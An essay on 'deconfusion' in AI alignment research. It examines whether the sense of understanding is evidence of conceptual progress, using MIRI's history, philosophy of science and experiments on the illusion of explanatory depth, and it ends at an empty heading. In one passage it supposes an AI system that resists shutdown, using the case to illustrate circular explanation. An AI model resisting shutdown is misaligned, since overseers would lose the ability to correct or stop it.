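# Mistaking the feeling of understanding for real conceptual progress in AI alignment

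## What deconfusion is, and how it can seem to have happened when it has not

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, define it more fully as working out how to design, train, inspect and test highly capable systems so that they produce all the outcomes their creators want and no others. Much of the work is experimental. A smaller part is conceptual, and the people who do it think terms such as "agent", "goal" and "optimisation" are still too muddled to support engineering and must be clarified first. They call this clarification deconfusion.

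The person trying to resolve a confusion usually also judges whether the attempt has worked, partly by how it feels. But a confusion that has been resolved can feel much the same as one the person has stopped noticing. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have all gathered some evidence on how often researchers mistake one for the other and what exposes the mistake, though seldom with each other's work in mind.

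### Two definitions of deconfusion

The term "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, explained deconfusion as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. At twenty these questions no longer confused him, although he was a lesser mathematician than the best minds of 1700 or Georg Cantor, who founded the modern theory of infinite sets. He had learned concepts that mathematicians after 1700 had worked hard to develop.

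Soares drew an important conclusion from this, that deconfusion can pass from one person to another. His historical example is Michael Faraday, who had mostly correct intuitions about electromagnetism but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and put the content into a few equations, which others could quickly build on. Soares thought something similar had happened with AI risk. In 1998 people answered worries about superhuman AI with remarks like "we could just unplug it", but twenty years later a fourteen-year-old could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This example is weaker than the example of infinity, because Cantor's readers learn to prove things, whereas informed people still dispute Bostrom's arguments. Rice and Manheim cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that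 anyone competent enough to build a superhuman AI would also be competent enough to test it.

In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi defines the idea more precisely. He describes deconfusing something as dissolving a confusion by reducing the object of thought to ideas one already understands better, "with an application in mind". For Shimi, a researcher looks for whichever version of a concept helps with that application, rather than for the concept's essence. He counts almost anything as an application, including curiosity.

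He also observed that confused people seldom know exactly that they are confused. They have a nagging feeling, and if they could say crisply what was wrong they would already have begun to put it right. So he listed some forms that confusion takes:

- contradicting oneself from one occasion to the next
- having too many intuitions to pull together
- sliding between meanings of one word, perhaps without noticing
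- having intuitions that cover only a sliver of the relevant cases
- disagreeing with someone and never finding the point on which the disagreement turns
- lacking a vocabulary that fits the subject

Shimi thought deconfusion was easier to check than its reputation suggests, because one can ask whether the new definition fits the original intuitions and whether it helps with the application. Both tests are weaker than they sound. The original intuitions were confused, so a definition that fits them closely may preserve the confusion. And if the application is satisfying someone's curiosity, only that person can judge whether the definition helped. The usefulness test is most informative when the application can visibly fail. Shimi applied this test to his own account of deconfusion and wrote that it had not yet "paid enough rent" to serve as a definition.

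### Feeling clear, being clear and showing it

Ordinary talk about "getting" something doesn't separate feeling clear, being clear, and showing that one is clear. Feeling clear is the experience of a topic making sense and no longer nagging. Some authors call this the sense of understanding, and others call it the sense of clarity. Being clear is the ability to think coherently about the topic, even when somebody asks an awkward question. Showing it means giving other people grounds to believe in that ability, through a proof, a prediction, a working device, or an answer to a question that nobody prepared for.

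Any of these can occur without the others. Faraday was largely clear about electromagnetism before anyone could state his ideas in equations. A student can follow every step of a proof about infinite sets and reproduce it, yet still feel that something is off. *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Paolo Mancosu, 2009) opens with Bertrand Russell's admission that one such result is "shocking to common sense". The danger for deconfusion is that people can feel clear when they are still confused.

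Conceptual progress is a change in concepts that lets people answer questions or do things they could not before. A researcher's relief is not enough to count as progress. The best evidence of progress is transfer, meaning that an idea still works on new cases or when other people use it.

### The infinity example, taken further

Soares ended his example once the confusion was gone, but it can be extended. Suppose that two people, Ruth and Tom, start with his childhood puzzle. If 8 + ∞ = ∞, then subtracting ∞ from both sides gives 8 = 0, which is absurd. Ruth hears a teacher say that infinity is not a number. The puzzle stops bothering her, because only numbers can be added and subtracted, and she never writes the equation again. Tom learns Cantor's way of comparing collections, in which two collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over on either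 side. Both now feel clear about infinity. Ruth hasn't adopted a false belief, since infinity is not among the numbers that children learn to add at school.

Now ask them whether there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Ruth has nothing to work with. She may reply that the question is meaningless, because "as many as" only applies to numbers. She may say that there are half as many, because every other whole number is even, or that both sorts just go on for ever. If someone presses her for a reason she will probably drift from one of these replies to another, which puts her squarely on Shimi's list. Tom writes down a rule that pairs each whole number with its double:

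0 ↔ 0, 1 ↔ 2, 2 ↔ 4, 3 ↔ 6, …, n ↔ 2n

Doubling pairs every whole number with exactly one even number, and every even number with exactly one whole number, its half. So there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

Tom can also go back and solve the original puzzle, which Ruth has only learned to avoid. He takes 8 + ∞ to be the size of a collection that contains the whole numbers and eight extra objects. He pairs the extra objects with the numbers 0 to 7, and each whole number n in the collection with n + 8. Nothing remains unpaired, so 8 + ∞ = ∞ is true. The error is in the subtraction. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, removing only those from 8 upwards leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. The removed collections all have the same infinite size, but the remainders differ. So "∞ − ∞" does not stand for any particular amount,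 and subtracting ∞ from both sides is not valid.

Tom's method can also give the answer "no". Cantor proved that no pairing exists between the whole numbers and the points on a continuous line. If every infinite collection had turned out to be equal in size, the method would have been little better than the slogan.

Right answers alone would not show that someone understands, because a person could memorise the sentence "there are as many even numbers as whole numbers". The way to find out is to ask about a different case, such as the multiples of seven or the square numbers. Tom can pair n with 7n, or n with n², but someone who has only memorised the sentence does no better than Ruth.

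Tom's own clarity has a limit. ThatsMaths' *The Sizes of Sets* (2023) sets the pairing argument beside a rival one, that the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers and so there must be fewer of them. The two ways of comparing always agree for finite collections, but they conflict for infinite ones, and we cannot keep both. Cantor's pairing method has dominated for over a century, but mathematicians have more recently built theories of "numerosity" in which a part is always smaller than the whole. In these theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* explains, there are fewer odd primes than odd numbers. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Infinity* (2021), lists the question in Mancosu's subtitle, whether Cantor's theory was inevitable, among those that philosophers still debate.

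Tom's full answer is therefore "yes, if having the same size means that a pairing exists". One of Ruth's guesses, that there are fewer even numbers, can also be made rigorous, but she had no way to know that or use it.

Ruth might well have rated her grasp of infinity highly before she was asked the question. The illusion of explanatory depth is psychologists' term for people's tendency to overestimate how well they could explain how something works. A new question with a checkable answer exposed the gap in her understanding, and mathematics has an endless supply of such questions.

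### Why alignment theory is exposed to the mistake

Alignment theory offers few ways to check whether an idea has been clarified. Much of it concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist, so a theorist who claims to have clarified what it would mean for such a system to have a goal cannot examine one to test the claim. Researchers also do not agree on how else to test it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. Biologists can run experiments and mathematicians can check proofs, but in philosophy, futurism and part of alignment research, people can only think about a claim, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith grants that relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but excludes it because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He finds the human record of evaluating conceptual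 research "pretty weak", and points to how widely and persistently people disagree in these fields. His examples include attempts to formalise agency, MIRI's work on reasoning under logical uncertainty, and early analyses of how a trained system might acquire goals of its own. He still expects that building superintelligence safely will need more such work, and notes that some of it becomes testable later, as older ideas about deceptive AI have with better models.

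In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that experimental science also relies on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. The commenter argued that repeating the experiments would not help, because one team had made a false assumption about what it was measuring and somebody had to think of that. Carlsmith agreed, but replied that biologists can test such an idea once they have it. That seems right about evaluation, but the objection still shows that people can have data and be confused about what the data mean.

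Another commenter offered a social explanation for the poor record. In science, people who see the truth early can gather evidence until the rest give in. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others like themselves. The commenter called this a first approximation and gave no data.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute also point out, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a task without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely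 accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. Physicists could safely be wrong for decades, but alignment researchers may not be able to, because they might discover their mistake only through a disaster. The paper is chiefly about research by AI agents, but this argument applies to human researchers too.

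In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares acknowledged that, for the moment, people had to discern the deconfusion behind its results mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding let anyone do. He did not regard this as damning, because the results were never meant to give engineers more power. He added that successful deconfusion usually sounds obviously true once somebody has stated it, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. Cantor's pairing rule does sound obvious once stated, but so does "infinity is not a number", so sounding obvious is not evidence that a statement has resolved a confusion.

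His best example was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down such a theory even in principle, and now they could. This meets the standard for conceptual progress, and anyone with the training can check the theorems. It is harder to say whether it is progress on alignment, and that judgment has to rest on abstract arguments. Rice and Manheim report that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks MIRI's theories will stay too imprecise for anyone to build several further layers of theory or engineering on them. They add that no academic discipline has embraced or fully evaluated this line of research.

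MIRI also reduced outside checks on its work by announcing, in the same update, that it would keep most of its research internal by default. It did so partly because insights into alignment might help others build more powerful AI, and partly because researchers said they thought more freely in private. Soares listed the loss of outside feedback as one of the drawbacks. He likened the unpublished work, at best, to Faraday's journal. That comparison is somewhat too favorable, because Faraday's journal recorded experiments that others could repeat.

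The outcome of that work is public in outline. In 2018 Soares reported that it kept opening up "new exciting-feeling lines of inquiry" and that none of the team expected it to die soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. It would be unfair to treat this as proof that they had mistaken a feeling for understanding, since they had called the research "blue sky" from the start, they gave it up themselves, and some of them still believed in the underlying theory. After about three years, in which the team had set out to build software to test its intuitions, Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

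## Philosophical arguments on whether the sense of understanding is evidence

The excitement that Soares reported about MIRI's unpublished work may or may not have been evidence that the work was sound. Philosophers of science have long argued about such feelings. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the field until the 1970s, thought they had no bearing on whether an explanation is good. For him, explaining an event meant deducing it from a general law and the circumstances. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts his view that a good explanation can lack the feeling of familiarity and a bad one can have it. His critic Michael Scriven replied that understanding isn't a private feeling. He argued that it is as testable as knowledge, and that teachers test it in examinations.

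### Trout's case against the feeling

J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that scientists and laypeople alike still accept an explanation when it "feels right". The philosopher Charles Peirce had compared a good explanation to a key that someone turns back and forth in a lock. Trout replied that alchemists surely felt the key turn too. Galen explained melancholy by black bile and was no doubt satisfied. Ptolemy said it was pointless to ask why heavy objects move towards the centre of the universe, since the earth was so clearly there.

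People can also learn without any such feeling. In speech experiments, listeners identified words faster and more accurately when they had heard the speaker before, although they did not know they had learned anything about the speaker's voice. Trout concluded that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

Trout traced much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, one of which is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84% showed the bias. Trout thought that people explaining an event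 are in the same position, because they already know the outcome and their account of what led to it soon seems like the only one possible.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people questions about causes of death and had them give the odds that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicians, economists and demographers have shown the same bias in their own fields. Trout suggested that such a settled feeling prompts people to stop looking for alternative explanations.

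He allowed one exception, that people's judgments of their own accuracy are systematically right when they already have a good theory of the subject. The exception does not cover deconfusion, because researchers take it up when they do not yet have a good theory.

Trout admitted that the feeling has sometimes accompanied secure explanations. Darwin called natural selection "so satisfactory" an explanation, and the physicist Jean Perrin thought the existence of molecules almost certain. But Perrin's case is weak support for trusting the feeling. His confidence came from widely different methods of measurement that all gave the same number, which would have been good evidence whatever he felt.

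Trout's list of famous errors establishes that false explanations can feel right, but to show that the feeling is worthless as evidence, he would need to show that false explanations feel right as often as true ones do. Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also criticised Trout for citing only studies of confidence in general, not of explanation, and noted that other psychologists have disputed whether people have a general bias towards overconfidence. Ylikoski thought that Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, in which people overrate how well they can explain everyday devices, support the worry better.

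### The replies of Grimm and de Regt

According to de Regt and colleagues, Stephen Grimm and the philosopher Peter Lipton both give the "aha" experience some value as evidence. Grimm does not treat it as a guarantee, and in *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015) he argues that people often cannot tell by reflection whether they understand something.

Grimm gives the example of a woman in a café who nudges her table with her knee and spills her cup. To understand the spill, one has to pick out the nudge as its cause, rather than the music, the time of day or the colour of the cup. One must also be able to anticipate what would have happened if the knee had stayed still, not just accept the cause on an expert's authority. Grimm calls this grasping how things depend on one another, and thinks it is the same whether the subject is a spilled cup or the US House of Representatives.

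Grimm then adds a further condition, that a reliable method must connect a person's picture to the world. Suppose someone has been duped into trusting animal entrails, and by a one-in-a-million fluke the entrails pick out the real cause of something. This person has an accurate picture and feels no doubt about it, but Grimm finds it hard to believe that the person understands, because the method is unreliable. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski had written that it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands. If Grimm is right, she is wrong, because the believer in entrails can't find the fault by looking inward. On Grimm's view the feeling can still be evidence, but people need some outside reason to think it reliable in the subject at hand.

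In *Making sense of understanding* (de Regt, 2004), Henk de Regt defends understanding against Trout's challenge by arguing for a pragmatic kind of understanding that does matter to knowledge. He agrees with Trout that the feeling of understanding has no such role. He relies instead on intelligibility, which depends on whether scientists have the skills to use a theory and whether the theory lends itself to their use. *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005) adds that which theories count as intelligible varies with the context and over time.

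In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin said that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory made that test unworkable. Erwin Schrödinger then complained that nobody could visualise Werner Heisenberg's version of the theory, and insisted that we cannot understand what we cannot picture in space and time. Heisenberg disagreed. A sense that a theory is unintelligible may therefore reflect a physicist's training more than any defect in the theory.

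In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, de Regt separates understanding from truth. To understand a phenomenon is to be able to use an intelligible theory to predict how it will behave, even if the theory is false. This explains how Ptolemy's astronomy could provide understanding, since people could use it to predict where the planets would appear. But it does not support a claim to understanding from a theorist who finds a framework intelligible and has never predicted anything with it. Although de Regt and Trout disagree, both identify understanding by what people can do, according to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, which places them at opposite ends of a spectrum of such views.

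### What a click is worth

A calculation with invented numbers helps to separate "the feeling is unreliable" from "the feeling is no evidence". Suppose that researchers in some field come up with 1,000 ideas, of which 10% are right. An idea "clicks" when it brings the sense of understanding. Say this happens with 90% of the right ideas and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 90 right ideas click, and so do 270 wrong ones. The chance that an idea is right, given that it clicked, is:

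(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

Suppose the researchers test the ideas that clicked with an independent check that passes 80% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones. Alternatively, suppose they show the ideas to like-minded colleagues, who approve 80% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Right ideas | Wrong ideas | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 100 | 900 | 10% |
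| Ideas that click | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Ideas that click and pass the independent check | 72 | 27 | about 73% |
| Ideas that click and win colleagues' approval | 72 | 189 | about 28% |

On these numbers the click is real evidence, since it makes an idea two and a half times as likely to be right. But three out of four ideas that click are still wrong. Trout and Grimm could therefore both be right, Trout that people have had more counterfeit than genuine experiences of understanding, and Grimm that the experience has some value. Ideas that don't click are much less likely to be right, with only 10 correct out of 640.

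The check and the colleagues are equally likely to approve a right idea, but the check lets fewer wrong ideas through. It would take about sixteen approvals of this quality, from colleagues who made their mistakes independently, to match one pass on the check, but like-minded colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. The check also loses its force if its designer relies on the intuition that made the idea click, because wrong ideas will then pass more often.

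The share of ideas that are right to begin with matters as much as the other figures. If half of all ideas were right, a click would raise an idea's chance of being right to 75%, which is enough to trust it for most purposes. Nobody knows the true figures for alignment theory or for most other fields. A young subject with few settled results probably has a low share of right ideas, and if so, a click is least reliable there.

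### Clarity as a signal to stop inquiring

The calculation treats the feeling of understanding as something that researchers weigh. In *The seductions of clarity* (Nguyen, 2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people more often use it to decide when to stop thinking.

People have too little time and attention to investigate everything. In a later address, *Hostile Epistemology* (2022), Nguyen lists things he had failed to look into that week, including his children's new vitamins and the background of a doctor he had just seen. People therefore need a quick signal for when they have thought enough about something, and Nguyen supposes that the sense of clarity is one such signal. When people are confused they keep going, and when a matter seems clear they give it lower priority and turn to something else. The signal has to be fallible, because people can only be sure they fully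 understand something by investigating it thoroughly, and the signal exists to spare them that.

He then describes how understanding feels. Scattered information falls into place, and afterwards one feels a lasting ease in classifying new cases, seeing connections, producing explanations and communicating them. A system of thought that makes all this easy will therefore produce a sense of clarity, whether or not it is accurate. It only has to do so before its adopters run into its faults, because once they feel clear they stop looking and may never find them. A designer who doesn't care about accuracy has an advantage, because they are free to make the system as satisfying as possible.

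Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's obvious example. They sort everyone into friends and enemies and readily explain almost any event. One flat-earth believer told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable". Believers can also dismiss contrary evidence from outsiders as the work of the conspiracy, and the ease of doing so adds a little to their sense of clarity.

His other case is the metrics that large institutions use. At a university where he once worked, departments had to code test scores against official learning outcomes. When he entered a new batch of scores, the database used them to support claims about his department, then the college, and finally the university's "Core Values". He could see exactly how each level supported the next and could produce justifications that administrators were sure to accept, all without anyone having to ask whether the scores measured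 a good education.

Nobody in this second case set out to mislead. Nguyen grants that institutions need standard measures. He compares the hazard to a superb pastry shop, which is a bad place for someone on a diet even though the baker means no harm. He also suggests that a measure may spread because it is appealing, whatever the reason for introducing it. The same could happen to a research group's vocabulary. Terms that make it easy to classify systems and explain their behaviour would be repeated, and newcomers who used them fluently would seem to understand more than those who did not.

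Nguyen calls his starting supposition a "plausible hypothesis" and asks for more empirical work. He supports it by arguing that it would explain several things that historians, sociologists and psychologists have observed separately, including that people more readily accept claims they process easily. But his cases could have other explanations, since people may hold on to a conspiracy theory out of loyalty or resentment, and staff may use a metric because their managers insist. Nguyen also concedes that Trout may be right about science and philosophy, which are long-term projects for whole communities, and limits his own claim to everyday decisions made in a hurry. Still, his account seems to apply to a theorist deciding whether a definition is good enough to build on, since that is an everyday decision made with limited time.

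The danger is greatest where mistakes are hard to see. Nguyen notes that if a theory of bridge-building is wrong, the bridges fall down, but moral and aesthetic questions have no such test. Alignment theory has few such tests. Nguyen advises people to grow suspicious of ideas that are effortless and "explain everything so wonderfully", as many have learned to be suspicious of food that tastes a little too good. True ideas can also be a pleasure to use, so clarity is no reason to reject an idea. Nguyen asks only that people investigate such ideas harder, which takes some time but does no harm to a correct idea.

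### Why scientists are not exempt

Ylikoski doubts that training and the habits of science protect researchers from mistaking the feeling of understanding for the real thing. He regards understanding as an ability, which people show by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do or answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The sense of understanding is a separate experience, useful for telling us when to stop inquiring but often mistaken. Scientists have the same minds as everybody else, and several features of their work may make the problem worse. Journals have rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, and students get no formal instruction in how to judge them. Scientists have no expert answer to compare theirs with. They must largely trust other specialists' claims to understand, though those specialists have reasons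 to exaggerate. They also often judge a theory by what it may explain in future, which is very hard to assess. Ylikoski notes that a scientist can easily judge a favourite theory by its promise and its rivals by their results so far.

He lists seven ways in which the illusion could arise:

- Familiar things do not seem puzzling, so people assume they understand them.
- People describe what led up to an event and think that they have explained it.
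- "Explanation" and "explanatory power" have several meanings, and people slide between them.
- A hypothesis does not specify exactly what it is meant to explain, or how much of the work the background assumptions do.
- The explanation restates the thing to be explained.
- People who feel sure that a hypothesis is true come to think that it explains more than it does.
- People work hard to master a difficult theory and mistake their grasp of it for a grasp of the phenomenon.

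Ylikoski presents these hypotheses as testable but speculative, since he had found little research on explanation among scientists. The last one looks especially relevant to conceptual work on AI, because a person can learn to draw every correct inference from a theory of agents and still be unable to predict what any actual system will do.

Ylikoski's remedy is to make explanations explicit enough for other people to examine. One method is to write the explanation as a deductive argument, which forces the author to state hidden assumptions. Another is to ask why one thing happened rather than some specific alternative. Suppose someone says that an AI system resisted shutdown because it is an agent. The deductive argument might be that agents resist shutdown, that this system is an agent, and that it therefore resisted. This argument is valid, but it explains nothing if the only reason to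 call the system an agent is that it resisted shutdown. Ylikoski admits that a deductive reconstruction will not catch circular reasoning, although it may make the circle easier to see, and that it does not help with vague filler terms. The contrastive question works better in this example, because calling the system an agent does not explain why it resisted shutdown rather than, say, a change to its instructions.

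Ylikoski does not claim that such exercises would make the feeling more accurate. Research on reading has found that it is hard to train people to judge their own comprehension, and he expects this to be harder still for explanation. Making claims public instead lets scientists rely less on the feeling. De Regt and colleagues report that he counts peer review among the practices that protect science in this way. How well it protects a small field depends on who the reviewers are. If they learned the same terms from the same people as the author, they are likely to find the same things obvious, and their approval will be worth about as much as the colleagues' approval in the calculation.

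## Experiments in which people overrate what they can explain

Ylikoski based his worry about scientists partly on experiments that two Yale psychologists, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, published in 2002. They coined the phrase "illusion of explanatory depth", and most later researchers have followed their procedure. These researchers generally agree that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, but disagree about why. If people lower their ratings for some reason other than noticing a gap in their understanding, the lower rating is poor evidence of a gap.

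### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people a scale from 1, for a shallow understanding, to 7, for an expert's, using explanations of a crossbow that deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7 as examples. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of these things work, and rated their understanding of those four again before anyone had told them whether their explanations were right.

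Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe some further stages. Participants answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and rated themselves again. They then read an expert's explanation and re-rated their earlier understanding in light of it. Finally, they rated their current understanding of the device. This last rating could go back up, which helps to distinguish a judgement about the device from a general increase in modesty.

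Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a device higher before they explained it than afterwards. When they repeated the procedure with other kinds of knowledge, the drop was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as the plots of films. It was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Because the drop depended on the kind of knowledge, Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion was not just general overconfidence. It is also easier to test oneself on a fact than on a mechanism. People can check whether they know the capital of Norway by trying to recall it, but few go through how a zipper works before saying that they know.

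In *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, Wilson and Marsh (2024) had 74 undergraduates (five later excluded) rate their understanding of twelve household devices and explain six of them. The average rating across all twelve fell from 4.12 to 3.40. The students began near the middle of the scale and came down by less than one point, so the "illusion" here doesn't mean that they thought they were experts.

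Other researchers have found the illusion in different groups. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested 48 children in each of three school grades and found that second and fourth graders had the illusion about devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion, which fits Rozenblit and Keil's view that the illusion differs from general overconfidence.

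### Why people might overrate themselves

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones, and that they mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. Ordinary language encourages the second mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. This person wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves work.

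A concept such as agency has no visible parts to mislead people, but alignment theorists could still easily confuse what a thing does with how it works. A theorist may be good at recognising behaviour that people call goal-directed and mistake this skill for knowledge of what produces the behaviour.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether the confusion accounts for the drop. They had 83 undergraduates rate fifteen things and later explain two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students got the 2002 wording, and others got instructions to rate only how well they understood the physical workings. The clearer wording shrank the drop considerably and removed it for the air pump. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz concluded that much of the illusion comes from people answering one question before they explain and a different one afterwards.

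They also tried to improve the explanations by having some students first list things similar to each device and state how these resembled and differed from it. The students' explanations were still shallow, and their ratings dropped more. Because they had given their first ratings before making the comparisons, the comparisons must have lowered the later ratings, perhaps by drawing attention to more that the students could not explain.

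Another explanation is that people fail to separate what they know from what others know. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports an experiment in which Sloman and Rabb described made-up phenomena to people. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on the same problem among researchers, suggests that search engines and AI systems will strengthen this effect as they become easier to consult.

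Similarly, a newcomer to a research group may feel that they understand a framework because they believe their senior colleagues do, even if the colleagues do not. Sloman and Rabb's experiment does not test this directly, since its participants had never met the scientists and had no reason to please them.

### What expertise does to the illusion

People who work on deconfusion are not lay people, so it matters whether expertise protects against the illusion. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that it often does not. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain many things in their field, but when they wrote full explanations, they realized they understood less than they had thought.

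Fisher and Keil studied both passive expertise, which comes from familiarity with a topic, and expertise from studying a subject at college. Participants with more education accurately judged their understanding of familiar topics but overrated their understanding of topics from their college subject. Fisher and Keil put this down to forgetting, because participants remembered that they had once known the subject but did not realise how much of the detail they had lost.

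This result applies most clearly to what theorists learned in earlier training. Someone who took a course in mathematical logic ten years ago and now uses its terms to discuss AI systems is in much the same position as the graduates. The result applies less clearly to a question that a theorist has worked on every day for the past year, since there has been little time to forget. Forgetting also cannot explain misplaced confidence about a question nobody has answered, such as what it would mean for a superhuman system to have a goal. If theorists overrate their grasp of such questions, there must be another cause.

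### Explaining one thing lowers the ratings of others

On the usual account, people who try to explain how a zipper works reach a step they cannot explain, notice the gap, and lower their rating of their own knowledge. This predicts that they will lower their rating for zippers but not for snow.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this prediction in three preregistered online experiments. Each participant rated how well they understood six things, explained one of them and then rated all six again. The first experiment had 240 participants and used six mechanical devices. The second had 327 and added a control group, who copied out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third had 264 and kept the control group, but asked about four other topics in place of four of the devices: how snow forms, how earthquakes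 occur, how legal immigration affects the American job market and how trade with China affects the average American.

| Experiment | What was rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device the person explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The other five devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The device the person explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The other five devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
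| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The topic the person explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | The other five topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

In all three experiments, people who explained one thing lowered their ratings of how well they understood the others. For example, trying to explain a speedometer made people less sure that they understood snow.

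People in the control groups, who had only copied text, also lowered their ratings, by 0.19 and 0.15 points. Some of the drop therefore comes from asking people the same question twice. They may think harder the second time, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. In the second experiment, people lowered their rating of the topic they had explained by 0.17 points more than the control group did, a difference that only just passed the usual statistical threshold on a one-sided test. In the third experiment, the difference was only 0.06 points. Most demonstrations of the illusion compare ratings before and after an explanation, and those without a control group will overstate the effect of explaining. Meyers and colleagues grant that control groups in earlier studies usually showed no drop, but those studies used a different design.

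Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that explaining a thing lowers confidence in it less than in everything else, because the pattern varied from item to item. Each participant also explained only one thing, so the figures for explained items come from one rating per person and are noisier than the rest. More people seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to explain something, which could also distort the comparison with the control groups.

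Participants could also have guessed that the researchers wanted lower ratings. Meyers and colleagues think this is unlikely, because in the third experiment people who explained either speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that topic higher afterwards but lowered their ratings of everything else.

The results also give some evidence against Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's idea that clearer instructions remove most of the illusion. In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues told participants to rate their ability to give a complete causal explanation. With the same six devices, first ratings were about half a point lower than in the first experiment, which did not include this instruction. But people still lowered their ratings of the explained device by 0.36 points, compared with 0.39 in the first experiment. The clearer instructions seem to have lowered people's first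 ratings without making those ratings more stable, though this is only suggestive because the comparison is between two separate groups of people.

Losing confidence in one area can also change how people treat advice in another. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, found that people moved no further towards economists' views than towards the general public's. But people who had just tried to explain something were swayed more by economists, even when the topic, such as how a helicopter takes flight, had nothing to do with economics.

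If the drop in ratings is partly a general loss of confidence, it cannot show where a person's understanding is weak. For example, someone who repairs zippers for a living might accurately rate their understanding of zippers at 5, fail to explain a helicopter, feel foolish, and then lower their zipper rating to 4. The new rating is less accurate, since they know as much about zippers as before. Similarly, when a researcher feels less sure of a theory after trying to explain something, the feeling may have little to do with that theory. The written explanation is more useful because the researcher can see which step is missing.

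### A model with two effects

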